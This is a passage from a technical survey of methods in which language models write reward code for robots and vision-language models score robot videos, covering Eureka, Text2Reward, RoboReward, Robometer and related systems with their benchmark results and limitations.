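The LLM first fills in a template that describes the motion in ordinary language, then converts the completed template into calls to the ready-made reward terms. Filling in the template brings out steps that the instruction leaves unsaid. Without it, the LLM often rewarded an open drawer but not moving the hand to the handle. The distance reward for the mug also left out the hand's movement.

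Language to Rewards also skips training. A planner called MuJoCo MPC simulates possible movements, carries out the start of the best one and plans again at the next step. A user therefore sees the result immediately and can correct it. Yu and colleagues got a simulated four-legged robot to stand up and moonwalk with four successive instructions. But the method needs a template for each type of robot and uses a fixed set of reward terms, which can't change from one phase of a task to the next.

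*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) has GPT-4 write the whole reward function. An expert first describes the simulator in a compact outline of Python classes and provides helper functions, for example to measure the distance between points on two objects. GPT-4 can include conditions in the function, such as rewarding the robot for approaching a cube until the gripper holds it, and then for lifting it. Running the code and returning the error messages to GPT-4 cut the share of faulty programs from 10% to nearly zero.

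Xie and colleagues sometimes also gave the LLM one expert-written reward from a similar task as an example, which generally helped. For picking up a cube, the resulting code separated the phases more clearly, while code written without an example added up all the terms. But an unsuitable example can mislead the LLM. In a door-opening task, code based on an example left out the door's movement, and the policy learned more slowly.

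Eureka also works without the expert's outline. A script extracts the part of the simulator's source code that defines the observations, and GPT-4 writes the reward from this excerpt and the task description. The prompt includes general advice on writing rewards but no templates or examples from other tasks.

### Comments from a user, or a search

Text2Reward also has a different revision step, in which the user watches a video of the trained policy, sees its learning curve and comments in plain language. For instance, one instruction was to make Ant lie down, with no mention of which way up. Ant lay the wrong way up, and one comment corrected this.

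Comments also helped with a harder task, stacking one cube on another. When GPT-4 started from an expert-written example, up to two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100%. The improvement was smaller when it started without one. Researchers played the user and gave the comments without being shown the code. They still knew a good deal about how robots fail at stacking, so the test doesn't show that a newcomer would do as well.

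Eureka replaces the user with a search:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs independently.
2. The computer trains one policy on each program that runs.
3. A success measure, such as the number of targets reached in a row, picks the best policy.
4. GPT-4 receives the winning program together with the history of each reward component and of the success measure.
5. It writes 16 revisions, and the cycle repeats for a total of five rounds.

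Ma and colleagues ran this search five times per task, so each result draws on up to $5\times5\times16=400$ programs and about as many training runs. Writing several programs at once protects against bugs, and in every environment at least one of the first 16 ran.

A second round of programs and detailed feedback both improve the results. Two rounds of 16 programs did better than 32 first attempts. When GPT-4 received only the success measure and not the history of each reward component, the average score on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%. The history can show, for example, that a component barely changed during training and may need a different scale.

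Each search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics cards, so all five searches took up to five days. All 29 tasks use a simulator that runs many robots in parallel. On a real arm, 400 training runs would take 600 hours if each took 90 minutes, as in the mug task.

| | Language to Rewards | Text2Reward | Eureka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tasks | 17 | 17 manipulation, 6 movement | 29 |
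| What people write | Instruction, motion templates, reward terms | Instruction, outline of the simulator, helper functions, sometimes an example reward and comments | Task description, success measure |
| Candidates per task | 10, each tested 50 times | One program at a time | Up to 400 programs |
| Access | Simulator state | Simulator state | Simulator state and part of its source code |
| How the robot gets its behaviour | Planning | Training | Training |
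| Against expert-written rewards | Not compared | Similar or better on 13 of 17 | Similar or better on 24 of 29 |

### The comparison with human experts

Language to Rewards solved 90% of its tasks. Its main competitor, Code-as-Policies, solved 50% by having an LLM string together ready-made movements such as opening the hand. This shows that rewards are a more flexible interface than a list of movements, but not how well an engineer's reward would have done with the same planner.

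Xie and colleagues did make this comparison, using expert rewards from two benchmarks, Meta-World and ManiSkill2. They tuned the training settings for the expert rewards and used the same settings for the generated ones. This favours the experts, which makes the 13 out of 17 result more convincing. The generated reward did better in some tasks, though not always because it was better designed. In a door task, the policy learned faster because the generated code left out the final phase, in which the expert's reward required the door to come to rest.

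The six movement tasks, which included flips for Hopper and leg-waving for Ant, had success rates of 94% to 100%, with 100 attempts per task. The researchers judged these attempts from videos and had no expert-written reward for comparison.

*Eureka* reports in its summary that its rewards "outperform human experts on 83% of the tasks", but this figure includes ties. In the detailed results, Eureka matched or exceeded the human reward on 24 of 29 tasks, or 83%. These were all nine tasks from the simulator Isaac Gym and 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks from a benchmark called Dexterity.

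The second headline figure is an average improvement of 52%. It uses the score

$$\frac{\text{Eureka}-\text{sparse}}{\lvert\text{human}-\text{sparse}\rvert}$$

where each name stands for the result of a policy trained on that reward. A score of 0 means no better than the sparse reward, and 1 means as good as the human one. Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging, since a few tasks would otherwise have dominated. One Eureka reward for opening a cabinet scored 11.98, for example, which would count as 3. So the 52% is an average over ratios with a ceiling and doesn't mean that the robots succeeded 52% more often.

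The human rewards came with the benchmarks. Active researchers wrote them when they designed the tasks, and the training settings are tuned to suit them, which again favours the human rewards. But the researchers did not write them for this comparison, and the number of versions they tried is unknown. Eureka tried up to 400 and kept the one that scored best on the same success measure later used in the comparison. Ma and colleagues retrained each final policy five times, which evens out lucky training runs but doesn't remove the advantage Eureka gained from this selection.

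At least one of the benchmark's human-written rewards was also poor. In that task, two simulated hands must hold a kettle and a bucket and bring the kettle's spout to the bucket. The reward includes a bonus for bringing them together, but only while the distances from each hand's five fingertips to its handle add up to less than 0.7. During training, the left hand's total averaged 0.88, so the bonus hardly ever applied. The policy trained with this reward succeeded 11% of the time. When Eureka started its search from this reward instead of from scratch, the success rate rose to 91%.

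Starting from the human reward improved the result on every task where Ma and colleagues tried it. This is probably the most useful finding for a designer who already has a reward that partly works. Ma and colleagues suggest that people are good at picking the relevant variables but less good at combining them. However, a designer could have found the fault in the kettle reward from the same training statistics, and nobody has compared Eureka with an engineer given equal computing power and the same number of attempts.

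Eureka also beat Language to Rewards by a wide margin on the harder tasks, even though Ma and colleagues built the reward terms for Language to Rewards from parts of the human rewards. But they had to replace its planner with reinforcement learning, so they tested only its reward format, not the whole system. Xie and colleagues made the same change and found that the format worked on only two of their ManiSkill2 tasks. The format reduces each object to a single point, which is too crude for something like a chair.

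A simulated Shadow Hand learned to spin a pen through many cycles in a row, a result with no human baseline for comparison. It first trained on a Eureka reward for turning the pen to random orientations, then continued with the same reward on a fixed sequence of orientations that make up a spin. Policies trained only on the random orientations or only on the sequence never completed a cycle. The training order, which people chose, therefore mattered as much as the reward.

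### Getting onto a real robot

Yu and colleagues had a real arm push and grasp objects, using an object detector, depth measurements and a printed tag to locate the objects and the table. They had to add a reward term for steady movement because the planner found movements that worked in simulation but that the real robot could not perform. Xie and colleagues trained policies in simulation to pick up and stack cubes, then ran them on a Franka arm, using a depth camera and an image-segmentation model to estimate the cubes' positions. Both groups present these results as videos, which show that transfer is possible but not how often it works.

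DrEureka (2024), a follow-up to Eureka, uses an LLM to write the reward code and also to propose how much the simulator's friction, masses and other physical properties should vary during training. Engineers usually vary these properties because a simulator never matches the real world exactly, and the policy has to learn to cope with a range of conditions. They normally tune the ranges by hand. The prompt also includes a request for safe behaviour, since a policy can earn a high reward in simulation with movements that would damage a real motor. The resulting policies were competitive with those from human-designed settings on two real-robot tasks, walking on four legs and turning a cube in a robot hand. A four-legged robot also learned to balance and walk on a yoga ball.

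### What the sentence leaves out

A user of Eureka types a task description, but the system also needs the simulator's code, its exact state, a success measure and hundreds of training runs. The success measure is the easiest of these to overlook. It isn't in the prompt or the reward program, but Eureka uses it to choose which programs to keep, so it is a form of supervision.

In most of the tasks this measure is short. For example, the cabinet counts as open when the door has moved more than 0.39 units. Such a rule is a sparse reward, so Eureka automates the step from a sparse reward to a dense one. That step is a large part of reward engineering, but automating it doesn't help a user who can't define success, as with the tidy shelf.

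The measure can matter more than the description. Ma and colleagues took their descriptions from the benchmarks, and some are wrong. The description for a task called DoorOpenInward is of closing an open door, but the measure counts a success when the door handles are more than 0.5 units apart, as they would be if the doors were open. If GPT-4 followed the description, its programs would score badly, and only the measure could correct the search.

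Ma and colleagues also tried Eureka without a success measure. A person watched a simulated humanoid run and commented in everyday language, and GPT-4 wrote one new reward per round. The researchers then showed 20 students videos of this runner and the one from the automatic search. A large majority preferred the runner trained with comments, although it was slower. The automatic search had measured only forward speed, and the person's comments added a preference for a stable gait.

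Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024), in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, tested how much reward code depends on extra information. They used three simulated Meta-World tasks: opening a drawer, hitting a ball into a goal and sweeping an object into a hole. For comparison, they also trained a reward model on a VLM's choices between pairs of images, as in RL-VLM-F. The VLM was PaliGemma, a small open model.

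| Source of the reward | Model | Extra information | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code using numerical readings | Llama 3 70B | none | 0% |
| Code using numerical readings | Llama 3 70B | background knowledge | 10% |
| Code using numerical readings | GPT-4o | none | 5% |
| Code using numerical readings | GPT-4o | background knowledge | 76% |
| Code using camera images | GPT-4o | none | 0% |
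| Code using camera images | GPT-4o | expert demonstration | 79% |
| Choices between images | PaliGemma | none | 72% |

The background knowledge describes how the environment works, much like the outline an expert writes for Text2Reward. The three highest results are within the margin of error of one another, so none is a clear winner. In this test, reward code worked only with both a strong model and extra information, while a weaker model could produce a useful reward just by comparing pictures.

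The difference between the 5% result and Eureka's success with source code alone is probably due to search. Eureka revises its reward programs over several rounds of training, and its rewards were on average worse than the human ones in the first round and overtook them only later. For numerical readings, Klissarov and colleagues followed the approach of Language to Rewards, which doesn't make such revisions. GPT-4o and Llama 3 also date from 2024, and newer models may need less help.

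Comparing images can also give poor results. On the sweeping task, the policy trained on PaliGemma's choices succeeded only 15% of the time. It did much better after Klissarov and colleagues fine-tuned PaliGemma on images from the task, with captions written by GPT-4o. About 100 images were enough for a clear gain, but the method then depends on the stronger model again. For a task in a simulator with readable variables, code is still the more natural choice because a person can inspect it. When a camera is the only source of information, comparisons need less preparation.

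### Removing the remaining inputs

Later methods try to remove some of these requirements. CARD (2024) replaces the user's comments with an automatic evaluator that analyses the policy's attempts and gives the LLM feedback on what to change. CARD also saves training runs by checking, before training on a new program, whether the program scores successful attempts above failed ones. If it doesn't, the LLM revises the code straight away. The same check can be run on a hand-written reward with a few recorded attempts, though a program that passes may still be hard to learn from. Auto MC-Reward, a related system, writes and revises reward code for Minecraft.

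CARD still needs a description of the environment in code. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) removes the need for both this and the success measure. Its system, LEARN-Opt, takes a plain-language description of the robot and the goal. One part writes a batch of reward programs, and another trains policies on them and records the resulting movements as numbers. A third part uses LLMs to write performance measures from the same description, ranks the policies by these measures and passes on the best reward program for revision.

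Cardenoso and Caarls report results comparable to or better than Eureka's. They also found that cheaper LLMs could produce programs as good as those from larger ones. However, the average program failed, and finding good ones took repeated runs. Removing the source code and the success measure therefore did not remove the need for many training runs. A user can learn little about the method from one failed reward, and can infer little about how a single attempt will turn out from the best reported result.

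Other work tries to reduce the training needed to test candidate rewards. Cardenoso and Caarls describe ORSO, which divides a limited amount of training among the candidates, giving more to those that look promising while still trying others. Unlike LEARN-Opt, it relies on a success measure written in advance.

When an LLM writes both the reward and the success measure, a misreading of the instruction can affect both. If the LLM takes "lie down" to mean lying on the back, it may reward that posture and then count it as a success. The statistics would look excellent, and the user would discover the misreading only by watching the robot.

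## Reward models trained on recordings of many robots

Unlike reward code, a VLM needs only camera images, but without training on robot data it often marks unfinished tasks as done. Since 2025, several groups have trained VLMs further on large collections of robot video. They do this once, and for each new task the user types a sentence describing it. The model then scores the video of each attempt against that sentence.

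The score usually estimates progress on the task, as a fraction or on a short scale. The user provides no more task data than in the CLIP experiments, but pretraining uses tens of thousands to a million recordings.

### Making failures out of successes

Public robot recordings contain few failures. Almost all of the roughly one million recordings in Open X-Embodiment are successful demonstrations, so a model trained only on them could fit its training data by labeling every recording a success. Researchers therefore produce other labels from the same videos.

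One way is to keep the video and swap the instruction. If a robot puts a pepper in a pot on the stove, the video is a success for that instruction, a partial success for putting the pepper on a shelf, and a failure for cleaning the pot. Lee and colleagues automated this for their reward model, RoboReward:

1. GPT-5 mini, a commercial VLM, receives one frame per second of a successful video and describes the scene, the movements and the final state.
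2. It plans instructions that the same video would satisfy only partly or not at all.
3. A small language model writes one instruction for each level of success below the top.
4. GPT-5 mini checks the results against the video, and the program discards or regenerates any that don't fit.

This takes too long to run while a robot practises, so Lee and colleagues used it only to produce training labels.

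Clipping keeps the instruction and cuts the video short, so the robot may have grasped the pepper but not moved it. Reversing adds examples of progress being undone, because a model trained only on forward videos could learn that scores always go up. For example, a program can play frames 1 to 6 of a successful video and then frames 5, 4 and 3, with progress labels that rise and then fall.

Intermediate labels can also come from a frame's position in the video. If a successful recording has $T$ frames, frame $t$ gets the progress label

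$$p_t=\frac{t}{T}$$

so frame 30 of 100 counts as 30% complete. Nobody has to label anything, but the recording has to end when the task does. The operators who steer robots often keep recording for a while after they finish. For *Robometer*, researchers watched ten recordings from each dataset and marked the typical end of the task, which took about two minutes per dataset. In one dataset it came at 70% of the recording.

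These labels are easy to produce, but they don't cover everything that goes wrong in practice. A video with a swapped instruction still shows a competent robot, whereas a policy in training may knock the pot over. Even so, removing the made-up failures from the training data raised the average error of a smaller RoboReward model from 0.85 to 1.45 points on a five-point scale. The error hardly changed on recordings from RoboArena, a project in which people score robot policies on one type of arm. The training data already included real failures from RoboArena, but these did not help the model recognise failures on other robots.

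### The five-level scale

Lee and colleagues chose their scale after a test in simulation. They trained VLMs to predict one of three rewards from video: success or failure, progress as a continuous fraction, or progress in five levels. They then used each model's predictions as the reward for improving a base policy on three robot-arm tasks. Policies trained on either kind of progress did nearly as well as policies trained on the simulator's true yes/no reward, while those trained on the learned yes/no reward did much worse. A correct yes/no reward is therefore good enough, but a learned one may be too unreliable. Any error in it reverses the whole reward, whereas a five-level prediction can be wrong by only one level.

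They chose five levels over fractions because people can label the levels more consistently. The examples in the table apply their definitions to the mug task.

| Score | Final state | Mug example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No relevant change | The mug has not moved |
| 2 | A small, insufficient change | The mug has moved slightly towards the coaster |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements unmet | The mug stands beside the coaster |
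| 4 | Right place, one minor requirement unmet | The mug is on the coaster, still in the gripper |
| 5 | Everything satisfied | The mug stands on the coaster, released |

The training set has 45,072 examples, each consisting of a video, an instruction and a score. One video can appear in several examples, so there are fewer recordings than examples. Lee and colleagues used another 6,232 examples to choose the best version of the model and 2,831 to test it. No task description appears in more than one of these sets. They trained the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, an openly available VLM.

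### A benchmark of 22 models

The test set is also a public benchmark, RoboRewardBench. A person checked every example in it and discarded those with the wrong score. The benchmark measures a model by its mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between its scores and the correct ones:

$$\text{MAE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lvert\hat r_i-r_i\rvert$$

where $r_i$ is the correct score for episode $i$ and $\hat r_i$ the model's. Suppose four episodes deserve 5, 4, 1 and 1. A model that answers 4, 3, 2 and 2 is off by one each time, so its MAE is 1. A model that answers 5, 4, 1 and 5 is right three times and off by four once, which also gives 1. The second model is more dangerous as a reward, because it gives full marks to a complete failure and a policy may learn to repeat that failure. The first never scores a failure above a success.

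For rough comparison, always answering 3 would give an MAE of 1.2 if all five scores were equally common. The table shows eight of the 22 models.

| Rank | Model | MAE, all datasets | MAE, RoboArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| 2 | GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| 4 | RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| 5 | Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 |
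| 7 | Qwen3-VL 8B, unadapted | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| 11 | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| 22 | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.607 | 1.443 |

The ranking dates from January 2026, so it omits newer VLMs. The first column may also be biased towards GPT-5 mini, which checked the generated labels before people did. The annotators saw its explanation when making their decisions, and RoboReward was trained on labels that had passed GPT-5 mini's check. The RoboArena scores come from people who watched the robots. On those recordings, GPT-5 mini did slightly worse than the unadapted Qwen3-VL 8B, and training on robot video reduced the error of Qwen3-VL 8B by only 0.08, compared with 0.23 overall.

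The overall figure gives each of 23 datasets the same weight, although one has 19 episodes and RoboArena has 1,000. It also hides large differences between datasets. RoboReward 8B had an error of 0.10 on one set of pick-and-place recordings and 1.39 on recordings of two arms unfolding a towel. On a set that includes table-setting and coffee-making, its error was 1.20, while a smaller Gemini model had an error of 0.10. For someone choosing a reward model, the result on the dataset closest to their own robot and task is more useful than the overall ranking.

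Lee and colleagues also tested whether a more accurate reward model trains a better policy. In the same simulated tasks, they trained policies using the original VLM and versions of one reward model from different stages of its training. Accuracy and policy success correlated at 0.83, which supports testing a reward model on recordings before using it to train a robot. But the models in this test were all versions of one VLM, scoring episodes from a single simulator, so the benchmark's ranking of 22 different models may not predict which will train the best policy for a new robot.

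### Two tasks on a real arm

For the real-world test, Lee and colleagues used a WidowX arm and a base policy already trained on demonstrations of many tasks. The policy generates each movement by gradually refining random noise. The reinforcement-learning algorithm, DSRL, leaves the policy unchanged and learns which noise to feed it. DSRL can therefore learn quickly, but it is mostly limited to movements the base policy can already produce.

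The arm practised for 6,000 steps per task and received a reward at the end of each episode. The reward came either from a person, who gave 1 for success and 0 otherwise, or from a model that scored the video from 1 to 5. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 is a commercial VLM that Google DeepMind trained for robotics. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
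|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward produced large improvements on two tasks that were not in its training data. But with 20 trials, the difference between 80% (16 successes) and 90% (18 successes) could easily be chance. The gap between RoboReward and Gemini is more convincing, especially on the toy monkey task.

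Gemini's mistakes show why accuracy at the end of an episode matters. It gave a 5 when the gripper had slipped off to the side of a closed drawer and when the toy was still hanging above the towel, but a 2 when the drawer was open. When asked to describe the video of the closed drawer, it identified the objects correctly but reported that the fingers had closed around the handle and pulled, apparently filling in what usually happens next.

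The best result in the table comes from a human judge, and Lee and colleagues did not test an engineered reward. The experiment therefore shows how much is lost when a model replaces a person's yes or no, but not how well a reward based on the drawer's position would have worked. Judging also took the person little work. Episodes lasted at most 70 steps, so 6,000 steps make at least 86 episodes, each needing one answer. If somebody has to reset the scene after each attempt anyway, answering adds little effort, and it gave better results than the reward model. A reward model becomes more useful with many tasks or many robots.

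The reward model used the instruction, but the base policy took its goal from a second input, a picture of the finished scene. Both had trained on recordings of the type of arm used in the test, so the test provides little evidence of how well they would work on unfamiliar robots.

### Adding comparisons and real failures

RoboReward needs a score for every example, which makes real failures hard to use. If a robot picks up a marker, drops it and picks it up again, it is hard to say how much progress it had made at each moment. Most people would still agree that a successful attempt was better. *Robometer* (March 2026) uses such comparisons to learn from failed attempts that have no progress labels.

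Its dataset, RBM-1M, contains over a million recordings from 21 types of robot, as well as videos of people. It also includes RoboReward's training data. The model is a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL with three small networks added, one for each part of its training loss:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{progress}}+\mathcal L_{\text{success}}+\mathcal L_{\text{comparison}}$$

The progress loss trains the model to place each frame in one of ten intervals between 0 and 1, using the frame's position in a successful video as the label. The success loss trains it to tell frames where the task is finished from frames where it isn't. Frames just before completion don't count towards this loss, because they often look the same as those where the task is finished.

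For the comparison loss, the model receives two videos and one instruction and learns which video better fits the instruction. Each pair contrasts a success with a failure, a forward video with a partly reversed one, or a video of the right task with one of another task. The model processes both videos together, so it can compare details directly. A version that scored each video separately and compared the totals with the Bradley-Terry formula ranked attempts much less accurately.

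They measured ranking on new recordings, which they made at three universities and kept out of the training data. They compared pairs of attempts at the same task that differed in quality and calculated Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs ranked in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A tau of 0.64 means that about 82% of pairs are in the right order, if there are no ties.

| Model | Order of frames in successful videos | Ranking of attempts (tau) |
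|---|---|---|
| Trained on progress and success only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| With comparisons added | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| With real failures added (Robometer) | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| TOPReward, Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.40 | 0.13 |

The middle column gives the correlation between a model's scores and the time in the video. It is almost the same for all three versions of Robometer, although the last version is about twice as good as the first at ranking attempts. A high correlation on successful videos is therefore little help in predicting how a reward model will score failures.

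Part of Robometer's improvement over RoboReward comes from its larger dataset, since a version trained only on RoboReward's data reached 0.55. RoboReward's five levels also produce ties, which earn nothing under this measure. When GPT-5 mini compared only the final frames of two attempts, as in RL-VLM-F, it chose the better attempt 56% of the time, against 83% for Robometer.

#### Practice without a human judge

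Robometer then trained a Franka arm with DSRL, starting from π0, a base policy for many tasks. The arm had to lift a bowl out of a tall dish rack and put it on a table covered with other objects. The reward model also detected when an episode had succeeded, so people only had to reset the scene.

After 10,000 steps, or about 40 minutes, the success rate over 20 trials had risen from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with RoboReward 4B. In a second task, the arm had to put a toy corn cob in a pot and then put the lid on. The success rate rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer but stayed at 20% with RoboReward.

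False successes explain much of the difference. During practice on the bowl task, RoboReward reported 51 successes, but 45 were false, often because the arm had picked up the wrong object. Robometer reported 18, all genuine. The comparison isn't entirely even, because RoboReward was trained to score finished episodes, and here it also had to detect when an episode was finished, which gave it many more chances to be wrong in each attempt. Robometer could still report false successes on other tasks. In the CriticHack experiments, it barely distinguished the requested drawer from the one above.

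The reward combined the model's progress score, between 0 and 1, with a hand-written penalty of 1 point for every step until success. A step with a progress score of 0.9 therefore still received −0.1. Without the penalty, the arm could have collected 0.9 per step by staying just short of the goal. In the two-part task, the penalty was 2 points per step during the first part, so that moving on to the second was always better.

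None of these real-robot tests included a human judge or an engineered reward based on the objects' positions. In a simulator called LIBERO, the researchers compared a version of Robometer with a sparse success reward on closing a drawer and closing a microwave. Policies trained with Robometer needed a quarter to half as much practice. The researchers had picked tasks that an agent could eventually learn from the sparse reward, and this version of Robometer had trained on other tasks in the same simulator.

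### Three separate outputs

Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) provide the best available comparison with an engineered reward in *Large Reward Models*. They trained three separate reward models from Qwen3-VL 8B. The progress model gives a frame one of eleven scores from 0 to 1. The completion model predicts whether the task is done. The comparison model takes an earlier and a later frame and returns +1 if the later one is closer to the goal and −1 if the earlier one is.

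All three reward models take their labels from where frames fall in videos of successful attempts or demonstrations. Wu and colleagues took 11 frames from each recording in 24 datasets of robots, people and simulations, and used no progress scores from people.

In tests on other videos, this training improved the progress model modestly. Its average error fell from 0.38 to 0.30, and it gave exactly the right score 13.9% of the time, compared with 13.1% for the unadapted VLM. Random guessing among the eleven scores would be right 9% of the time. The completion model hardly improved, going from 69.2% to 69.4%. Some of the errors may come from the labels, since two people who work at different speeds can reach the same position at different fractions of their recordings.

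Wu and colleagues then used several reward models to improve a base policy in the ManiSkill3 simulator. The engineered reward in this test had access to simulator state.

| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 55.6% |
| Engineered, from simulator state | 60.7% |
| Large Reward Models, progress | 58.9% |
| Robometer 4B | 57.4% |
| Large Reward Models, completion | 57.0% |
| Large Reward Models, comparison | 56.6% |
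| Sum of the three outputs | 55.3% |
| Unadapted Qwen3-VL 8B, progress | 54.4% |
| RoboReward 8B | 53.4% |
| TOPReward | 51.1% |

The progress model achieved about two thirds of the improvement from the engineered reward. But that improvement was only 5 points, and each row describes a single trained policy. Repeated evaluations of the same policy typically varied by 1 to 3 points, so the order of neighbouring rows means little. Adding the three outputs didn't help either. They are on different scales, so one can outweigh another in the sum.

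RoboReward greatly improved the base policy on the WidowX but made it slightly worse in this test. It was again used in a way it hadn't been trained for, this time giving a new score every ten steps. A reward model that helps with one robot and one way of using its scores won't necessarily help with another.

Wu and colleagues also tried the progress model on real robots, without trial-and-error practice. For each of four tasks, they recorded 60 attempts by the base policy and scored a few frames from each. They repeated the best attempts in the training data, cut promising ones off soon after their highest score, and discarded the rest. They then trained the policy to imitate what was left. The table gives success rates over 60 trials.

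| Task | Base policy | Scores from unadapted Qwen3-VL | Scores from the progress model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy giraffe into a bowl | 38% | 45% | 57% |
| Can onto a cube | 43% | 32% | 55% |
| Open a drawer | 47% | 18% | 62% |
| Pull a tissue from a box | 8% | 95% | 88% |

The specialised model improved all four policies, while the unadapted VLM made two of them worse. Neither was compared with a person choosing the attempts, so it is unclear how much better the selection could have been. That comparison would have been easy to add, since labelling 60 recordings takes only a few minutes.

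### What a new task requires

Four systems from 2025 take different approaches. The table draws on the descriptions in *Robometer* and in the survey by Zhang and colleagues.

| System | Output | What it needs for a new task |
|---|---|---|
| ReWiND | Progress at each frame | A sentence, once the model has trained on demonstrations of other tasks |
| VLAC | Change in progress between two frames, from −1 to 1 | A sentence |
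| SARM | Progress through a task with several stages | Training recordings with the stages marked |
| Robo-Dopamine | Change in progress between two states, combined into a running score | A sentence, a picture of the goal and one demonstration for further training |

ReWiND introduced the partly reversed videos that Robometer later adopted. It is a small network, designed for small datasets, that works on the output of fixed image and text models. When trained on Robometer's million recordings, it ranked attempts no better than chance. A larger version also failed, so the newer models' advantage seems to come from starting with a pretrained VLM as well as from the extra data.

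VLAC was trained on about 300,000 recordings of robots and people, and it also produces the robot's actions. Scoring each change in progress suits reinforcement learning, because an action that undoes earlier work immediately gets a negative number. But Zhang and colleagues point out that errors build up when a program adds these changes together. If a model overstates each change by 0.02, the total is 0.6 too high after 30 steps, so a task that has barely begun looks more than half finished.

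SARM is meant for long tasks. Its stage labels show the model which part of the task the robot has reached, but they take work to produce. Robometer avoided this work in the corn task by using a VLM to split the instruction into two parts.

Robo-Dopamine requires the most from the user: a picture of the goal, which can settle details that a sentence leaves open, such as how a towel should be folded. It learned from about 100,000 recordings. It reached a tau of 0.45 in the Robometer tests, close to RoboReward's score, but it ran without the goal picture, so this result probably understates its ability.

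When a sentence alone gives poor scores, users can also train the model further. On a collection of 11,000 recordings of robot failures and corrections, this raised Robometer's tau from 0.44 to 0.79, using a method that needs only one graphics card. The same training applied to the original Qwen3-VL gave a tau of only 0.07. Labelled failures can therefore be much more useful for further training when the model has already been trained on robot recordings.

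### Time, memory and speed

Zhang and colleagues note that many of these methods assume that later frames are closer to completion. Labels based on frame position also assume that progress is even. Suppose a robot takes six seconds to reach a jar, one to grip it and three to unscrew the lid. When it touches the jar, the label is 60%, although the difficult part is still to come. A policy trained on such labels gets most of its progress reward for reaching the jar. The label also keeps rising while the operator hesitates, even though the task is not progressing.

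Long tasks can need more carefully written instructions. With the short instruction "Make coffee", Robometer's score stalled or fell during a successful attempt, because some steps take the gripper away from the cup. The score rose steadily with a longer instruction that listed the steps.

A single image may also leave out what matters, such as whether the robot has already added salt to a covered pot. Showing the model more of the video helps, but Zhang and colleagues point out that long inputs are harder to use while the robot is moving. Robometer receives only eight frames, spread over the video so far, so a brief event early in a long task can fall between them. It also receives no force measurements, so a weak grip looks like a firm one until the object slips.

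These reward models are slower than a line of reward code. On one graphics card, Wu and colleagues measured 0.36 seconds for a progress score and 0.34 for a completion check. The comparison model took 7.1 seconds because it writes a short explanation first. To save time, Wu and colleagues requested a score only every ten steps and reused it in between. Their simulated training took about 768,000 steps, which required about 76,800 scores. Computing these one after another would take almost eight hours with the progress model and more than six days with the comparison model, though several cards can share the work. Scoring twice as often did not consistently improve the policies.

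Robometer avoids some of the delay by storing each step first and adding its progress score later, which is possible because the learning algorithm uses stored practice. The success check can't wait, because the arm would keep moving after the task is done and might undo it.

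## Adding a few demonstrations or corrections

The WidowX arm that learned from RoboReward's scores started from a policy trained on demonstrations of many tasks. A user can also record a few demonstrations of the new task. These can clarify a vague instruction, which helps to get the reward right. They can also give the policy a starting point close enough to success that a yes/no reward works.

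### What "stay away" means

Suppose a user guides a robot arm by hand as it carries a cup of coffee around a laptop. The user may want to keep the coffee away from the laptop, keep the cup near the person at the table, or have the arm move in curves. The instruction "Stay away" is also ambiguous by itself, because it could refer to the laptop, the table, or the person. The path and the instruction together leave far fewer possible goals.

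Fitting a reward to demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, combine it with two language models:

1. The user records a demonstration and gives a short instruction.
2. GPT-5 receives the instruction, the recorded path and the shortest path between the same two points. It returns a fuller instruction that explains the difference, such as "Stay away from the laptop".
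3. GPT-4o marks which of the 19 numbers describing the scene matter for that instruction.
4. A program fits a reward model to the demonstrations and penalises it for relying on the other numbers.

The 19 numbers are the gripper's position and orientation, the positions of the person and the laptop, and the height of the table. For the laptop instruction, only the six coordinates of the gripper and the laptop matter.

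The fitting assumes that people usually choose paths with a high total reward. If $R(\tau\mid\ell)$ is the total for path $\tau$ under instruction $\ell$, the probability of the path is

$$p(\tau\mid\ell)=\frac{e^{R(\tau\mid\ell)}}{\int e^{R(\tau'\mid\ell)}\,d\tau'}$$

where the integral covers every path the arm could have taken. With only two possible paths, this would be the Bradley-Terry formula for comparing clips. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded paths as probable as possible.

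With few demonstrations, a wrong reward can fit just as well as the right one. If the person always sat on the side away from the laptop, a reward for approaching the person would explain every path. The penalty in step 4 deals with this:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{mask}}=\sum_{s}\sum_{j}(1-m_j)\,\bigl|r(s^{(j)}\mid\ell)-r(s\mid\ell)\bigr|$$

Here $m_j$ is 1 if number $j$ matters and 0 if it doesn't, and $s^{(j)}$ is the state $s$ with a random amount added to number $j$. If changing one of the person's coordinates lowers the reward from 2.0 to 1.4, that adds 0.6 to the penalty. A reward that depends only on the distance between the gripper and the laptop doesn't change, so it adds no penalty and training favours it.

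Deleting the irrelevant numbers would be simpler, but if GPT-4o wrongly marked the laptop's position as irrelevant, the reward model could not learn about the laptop. With the penalty, the model can still use a wrongly marked number if the demonstrations give strong evidence that it matters.

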